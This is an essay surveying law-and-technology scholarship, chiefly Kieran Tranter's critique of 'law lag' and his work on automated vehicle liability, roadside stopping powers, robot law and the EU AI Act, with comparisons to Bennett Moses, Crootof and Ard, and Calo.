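1. A technology may need special laws to ban, restrict or encourage it. Railways endangered workers and local communities, for example, but governments also subsidised their construction.
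2. It may be uncertain how existing law applies. When a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, an appeal court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property.
3. A rule may cover too much or too little. An American rule of evidence admitted business records without their author's testimony only if they were original entries or first permanent copies. Computers constantly update their records and discard the originals, so many courts altered the rule.
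4. A rule may be obsolete. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Blood tests later made it much easier to rule out paternity, and in 1980 the state changed the law to allow them as evidence.

Legal rules rest on assumptions about what people can do, and new technology changes what they can do. Drafters can reduce ordinary vagueness, for instance by stating whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles. But they can't write a clear rule for a machine that nobody has imagined, a limit Bennett Moses takes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Legislators may therefore have done nothing wrong when a rule stops working.

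The classification also helps readers test a claim that the law lags behind technology, because the writer has to say which kind of problem exists. Sometimes no problem exists, as with the electric can opener, which required no change in the law. Bennett Moses recalls the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocking a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

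Bennett Moses also does not assume that a better statute is always the answer. A legislature could replace a rule requiring anti-lock brakes with one requiring a short stopping distance. The new rule would treat existing kinds of brake equally, but it would still exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Courts, agencies and law reform bodies therefore have to keep adjusting the law as technology changes. Her work provides some of the study of legal change that Goding and Tranter find missing elsewhere, and they credit her as one of the few scholars to have attempted it.

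The four kinds of problem show that law lag can be more than a professional mood, but they don't answer Tranter's claim that law is itself a technology. Bennett Moses excludes legal techniques from the definition of technology because a new regulatory technique is already a legal change, so asking how it affects law would be circular. Bennett Moses notes that the article itself might count as a technology under some definitions, and leaves for "another day" whether the article is too technical a response.

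### General methods for technology law

Some American scholars still aim at reform but don't want to start afresh with every invention. Crootof and Ard object that studying one technology under one branch of law at a time hides recurring questions and leads to "regular reinvention of the regulatory wheel". Their framework has three layers: application uncertainties, about gaps and overlaps in existing rules; normative uncertainties, about whether the rules still serve their purposes; and institutional uncertainties, about whether courts, agencies or legislatures should respond. They also see law and technology as shaping each other, so at least part of Tranter's complaint that lawyers treat technology as an outside force does not apply to them.

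Michael Madison reviewed Crootof and Ard's article in 2021 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend work they like. Madison praised it as a field guide, but noted that Crootof and Ard never apply the whole framework to a single case and leave the comparison of institutions to a later paper. He also reported that they describe the framework as an "idealized template". They present a template as something the field lacks, whereas Tranter uses the word as a criticism.

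They have since turned the framework into teaching material. A draft chapter of their coursebook, *Technology Law* (2025), covers, in order, motivations and context, legal uncertainties, the preferable regulatory approach, and possible regulatory actions. The finished book came out in 2026, and the University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026) describes it as the first open-access coursebook of its kind.

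The American legal scholar Ryan Calo proposes another general method in *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025), which has four steps:

1. Define the technology and distinguish it from others.
2. Work out how it changes what people can do, and whom it affects.
3. State the values behind the analysis. The scholar may want to restore the situation before the technology arrived, advance an existing goal such as efficiency, or argue for a new state of affairs.
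4. Choose and justify a legal intervention, after asking whether the government should regulate at all.

The method refines the template more than it departs from it, since it still starts with a technology and ends with a decision about what law should do. One of Calo's own applications follows the usual order of new device, legal gap and reform. It concerns augmented reality, which places digital images over what a person sees. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, concentrates on the physical world, but a digital overlay can harm someone without touching them. Calo therefore proposes that people should be able to sue over "contemporaneous alteration of the perceived environment".

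But Calo rejects as a myth the idea that new technology is ungovernable, including the "pacing problem", the belief that technology outruns democratic decision-making. He thus drops much of the law-lag story while keeping the aim of reform. His third step also requires scholars to state which future seems desirable and why, which Tranter's typical author leaves unstated. However, none of the steps requires research into how earlier laws came about, and Calo still treats law as a set of levers. He would probably not see that as a fault, since he holds that law "must decide who owes what to whom".

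The 2026 reviews are favourable. Daniel Gervais, also writing for Jotwell, opens by describing how scholars declare each new technology "disruptive" and commentary multiplies. He welcomes Calo's method as a remedy for this habit, but suggests that readers may want more about power and inequality. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, adds that people outside government also make rules, citing moderators on the discussion site Reddit, who were among the first to regulate AI-generated content online. Neither reviewer mentions Tranter, though both discuss the habits he criticised.

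Wu also proposes working in the opposite direction, from law to technology. A researcher might collect every statute that mentions "autonomous vehicles", judge the statutes against a stated standard, and then ask what lawmakers took such a vehicle to be. This is closer to what Tranter asked for than Calo's method is, because it begins with existing laws.

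## Driverless cars, robots and AI, 2016 to 2026

Five years after describing the template, Tranter largely followed it in the article *The Challenges of Autonomous Motor Vehicles for Queensland Road and Criminal Laws* (2016). Tranter took a technology that had barely arrived, looked for places where Queensland law did not fit it, and recommended reforms.

### Who gets the ticket

The article sorts cars into five levels of automation, from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 4, where the car needs nobody on board. Tranter then works out who would be liable at each level.

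Queensland's road rules apply to a "driver", who must be a person in control of the vehicle. In a level 4 car, software controls the steering, accelerator and brake, and software is not a person. If the car runs a stop sign, neither the occupant nor the car gets a ticket. The same can happen at level 3, where people may stop watching the road but must take over when the car prompts them. Tranter imagines such a car following traffic in a jam, braking suddenly and blocking an intersection. The rule forbids a driver from entering a blocked intersection, but the person in the driver's seat did not decide to enter it.

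Drink-driving law covers more people, because it applies to anyone "in charge of" a vehicle, and the courts have included people who are merely able to set it in motion. A drunk person alone in a level 4 car would therefore commit an offence, although the same person could legally ride home with a sober friend driving. The offence of dangerous driving applies to a "person who operates" a vehicle. If a level 4 car malfunctioned, an occupant who didn't know about the fault would probably escape conviction. The manufacturer might be convicted, since Queensland courts can convict companies and this offence does not require intent.

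Tranter concludes that much of the law is "adaptable". Existing offences seem to cover someone who hacks a car or kidnaps its occupant by remote control, though finding the hacker and proving the case would be harder. For the road rules, Tranter recommends California's approach, which treats whoever switches on the automated system as the driver, so that person would get the ticket if the car blocked an intersection.

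The article is calmer than the scholarship Tranter criticised. It dismisses the fear of anarchy on the roads as "alarmist" and finds several areas where the law needs no change. But it still depends on an imagined future, taken partly from manufacturers. Nissan and General Motors had promised fully autonomous cars by 2020, and neither delivered.

Tranter calls it "a common approach" to model how a technology might develop and then test existing law against the models, and cites the 2011 template article in a footnote as the source. The citation bears on whether Tranter is being inconsistent, because the article was written to criticise this approach and is now used as authority for following it. Tranter doesn't comment on the tension.

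### Stopping a car that has no driver

Tranter continued this work for the National Transport Commission, an Australian government body that develops transport rules. Brady, Tranter and Bennett (2021), in *Applicability of State and Territory Roadside Enforcement Powers to Automated Vehicles*, searched the laws of every state and territory for powers that police and transport officers could use on automated vehicles. They identified a "driver dilemma". In South Australia, for example, an officer may direct "the driver of a vehicle to stop". A driver must be a person, meaning a human being or a company, and an automated driving system is neither. When the system is driving, the officer therefore has nobody to direct. Even if the car could recognise a police signal perfectly, the officer would still lack the legal power to give the order.

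Some powers avoid the difficulty because they extend to owners or passengers. Officers also have wider powers over heavy vehicles, which the law supervises more closely to protect public safety. They can usually stop a private car only if they suspect an offence, a limit that Brady and colleagues connect with respect for private property.

The same three authors proposed a reform based on a similar contrast in their 2025 article, "Automated Vehicles, the 'Driver Dilemma', Stopping Powers, and Paradigms of Regulating Road Traffic". According to Charles Darwin University's media release, *But officer, I wasn't driving!*, they found that most Australian passenger transport laws give officers power over the vehicle. In New South Wales, officers can stop a taxi or hire car whoever is driving it. Mark Brady, the lead author, wants road traffic law to follow this model. A conference abstract, *Roadside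 Enforcement Powers and Automated Vehicles*, makes the same case for the European Union and adds that such powers do not depend on anyone having done wrong. Extending them to private cars would remove the requirement of suspicion, which also protects the people inside, who still have an interest in being left alone when software is driving.

The car research shares much of the template's vocabulary. The 2021 report has a part called "Gap Analysis" and describes the break between car and human driver as the critical "disruption", the word Tranter had objected to in 2017. The 2025 release opens by saying that traffic legislation is "not up to speed". A press office probably chose that phrase, but it is an example of the hype about catching up that Robb and Tranter had described a year earlier. Other universities use similar language. The full headline of the University of Melbourne's *'Supervised'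 self-driving cars are here* adds that Australia's laws aren't ready and offers three ways to fix them.

In other respects, the research supplies what Tranter found missing elsewhere. The 2021 report explains that officers' powers grew piecemeal over 110 years, often in response to local worries such as noisy or reckless driving. It cites Tranter's history of the 1909 Motor Car Act. The history is of practical use because the older law of taxis and buses provided the model for reform.

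Brady and Tranter (2024), in *Submission Automated Vehicle Safety Reforms*, support a national law and a national regulator, but they also ask who would bear the costs when a company stops supporting the software that drives its cars. In January 2023, 43 per cent of Australia's registered vehicles were more than ten years old. First Nations communities in remote areas often depend on cheap second-hand cars, and a car without manual controls would be useless once its software lapsed. General Motors' departure from Australia shows that a manufacturer may leave while its cars are still in use. Brady and Tranter suggest requiring more than twenty years of support, making manual driving possible in every automated car, or creating a body of last resort to maintain abandoned systems.

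All these proposals treat law as a tool for chosen ends. So does the aim stated on Tranter's QUT page, *Professor Kieran Tranter*, which is to make humanity's technological future better than its past. If the instrumental view of law is as dangerous as Tranter argued in 2007, it is hard to see why it would be safe for cars. His complaint about narrowness holds up better. The driver dilemma is a gap anyone can verify in the statutes, and an officer who cannot lawfully stop a car has a practical problem. For this problem the template was the right form, and Tranter and his colleagues improved it by adding history and attention to poorer drivers.

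The work has also reached government. *On-road enforcement for automated vehicles*, a National Transport Commission discussion paper, lists the 2021 report in its table of contents as relevant earlier work, along with powers to direct an automated driving system. Tranter thus belongs to the "techno-elite" of advisers that he and Goding criticised, also in 2021.

### Robots as separate beings with bodies

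In 2023, Goding and Tranter examined legal writing on robots, which they say entered the mainstream after 2015. They sampled work presented as robot law, including writing on AI and other automated technology. They argue that most of it shares a "human paradigm" with science fiction, in that lawyers picture robots as separate beings with bodies and see them through worries about the human future. They support this argument with selected quotations but do not count how many articles fit it.

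They trace the picture to two writers. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek gave English the word "robot" with his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which a company mass-produces artificial workers who eventually exterminate humanity. The American author Isaac Asimov disliked the idea that engineers would build dangerous machines without safeguards, so his robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to injure people. Asimov's future is mostly prosperous while Čapek's is a massacre, but both writers are chiefly interested in what becomes of humanity. Each robot has its own body and remains distinct from people unless it finally becomes human. Later films largely keep to this pattern. Even when the enemy is a computer network with no single body, the heroes tend to win by destroying its physical core.

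In legal writing, the worry about human futures is most visible in introductions. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write that robots "infiltrate deeper into our public spaces" every week. The emphasis on bodies appears in definitions and examples. Ryan Calo defined robots in the fullest sense as physical objects, and other scholars borrowed the definition. Lawyers write more often about cars, drones and humanoids than about a robot financial adviser that gives negligent advice. They also usually treat people as separate from robots, as their users, consumers or victims.

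Goding and Tranter argue that this picture hides automation that has no single body. Driverless cars can illustrate the point, though the example is not theirs. A car looks like one machine, but it may exchange data with nearby cars, and a remote operator may steer it from an office. Brady and Tranter note in their submission that safety may then depend on the internet provider. A lawyer who examines only the car could overlook the provider.

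The picture also obscures the merging of people with digital systems. A level 3 car is a modest case, since control passes between person and software during one journey. Goding and Tranter expect the merging to go further, with combinations of people and autonomous technology becoming new makers and subjects of law. They expect the boundary between people and machines to become harder to draw, not machines to replace people as in *R.U.R.*

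The evidence for the paradigm is uneven. An alarming first paragraph doesn't show that the analysis after it is wrong, and Goding and Tranter acknowledge that much of the analysis is sophisticated. They also list exceptions, such as a definition of robots that covers the tax software TurboTax, and a discussion of Vital, an AI that sat on a company board. A machine's body also matters to lawyers for reasons unrelated to film. Machines injure people by hitting them, and the 2025 proposal on stopping powers works because an officer can identify a particular vehicle. A court that awards damages also has to decide who pays, however closely people and machines merge.

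### AI as an external thing

Arvidsson and Tranter find a similar separation in the legal debate about AI. Some people in the debate rely on property and contract and others want a regulatory state, but both groups treat AI as an external thing. Arvidsson and Tranter see the regulatory view in the European Union's AI Act of June 2024, and associate it with technical standards and "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can test new systems. The two sides overlap, since people who favour regulation also hope it will secure AI's benefits.

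The charge of treating AI as something external only partly fits the AI Act. The Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products, but it places duties on the companies that supply and use these systems. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the law already covers the relation between person and machine.

Arvidsson and Tranter propose two other ways to think about AI and law. The first starts from the fact that modern law grew up around writing, printing and filing, which digital systems are displacing. Some people respond by building law into software, for example by drafting rules that a computer can apply. Arvidsson and Tranter add that somebody must then choose the values in the software, and complain that legal scholars have left this choice to designers with thin ideas of fairness and transparency. The choice would matter for the level 4 cars in Tranter's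 2016 article, which he expects manufacturers to program with the road rules. A legislator could require manufacturers to disclose how they translated each rule, and could decide who must approve the translation.

The second alternative comes from Donna Haraway's work on cyborgs. If tools have always helped to make people what they are, lawyers should study people and machines in combination. The symposium that Arvidsson and Tranter introduce includes more concrete work. Joaquín Santuber, Mariana Costa Morais and Kristina Tica built an art installation in which visitors press big red buttons to respond to software that flags threats in video. Arvidsson and Tranter describe the experience as alienating and exhausting, which should concern a legislator who relies on human oversight as a safeguard. Chris Dent wrote a story about an AI that continually recalculates its assessment of someone.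 He contrasts this with a legal decision, which a person makes at a recorded time. Appeal deadlines often run from that time, so a legislator would have to specify when a continuous assessment counts as a decision.

Neither alternative specifies who should compensate a person harmed by an AI system or how much testing legislators should require. For those questions, the regulatory approach that Arvidsson and Tranter call orthodox remains more useful. Their alternatives help earlier, when lawmakers are deciding what to regulate.

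The AI Act also complicates the claim that law lags behind technology. The EU drafted its duties for high-risk AI years before it chose to delay them. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment in force since 27 July postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. If European law lags behind high-risk AI, the lag is therefore in when the duties apply.

### "Not ready" for humanoid robots

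A recent news report illustrates the template, though it is not one of Tranter's own examples. Scottish Legal News' *UK laws 'not ready' for humanoid robots* (2026) covers a warning from Carl Strathearn, a computer scientist at Edinburgh Napier University. The new technology is the humanoid robot, which is getting cheaper and which anyone can buy online. The crisis event has not happened yet, but Strathearn expects that a single major incident could affect the whole industry. He uses science fiction to show that the subject is serious, saying that humanoid robots have become "science fact". The warning then describes the lag, with technology developing "faster than the safeguards around it", and ends with a call for reform: "The time to act is now."

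Strathearn warns that choreographed videos exaggerate what robots can do, and that many robots struggle outside controlled settings. If robots can't yet cope with an ordinary street, Parliament may have longer to act than "now" suggests, though a clumsy robot can also hurt people.

The report says that no specific UK laws govern the use of these robots in public spaces or around children. It omits general laws that already apply. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 prohibit producers from selling unsafe consumer products. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows a person injured by a defective product to claim compensation without proving negligence. Employers who put robots in factories have duties under health and safety law, and data protection law limits what companies can do with footage from a robot's cameras.

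The UK has also sometimes begun work on regulating new machines before they became common. In 2018 a government centre asked Britain's law reform bodies, the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, to review how the law should regulate automated vehicles. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* describes a scheme for checking vehicles before they go on the road and monitoring them in use.

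There does seem to be a narrower gap, because most of the general laws bind producers, sellers and employers, and apply much less to private owners. If someone sent a robot with no defect through a crowded shopping street and it knocked over a child, the family would have to prove that the owner was negligent, and even then the owner might be unable to pay. Car owners must carry insurance for this reason, but no equivalent rule exists for humanoid robots. Compulsory insurance might be worthwhile if many people took robots into public places and accidents were common. Strathearn, as reported, gives no figures for how many people do so or how often accidents happen.
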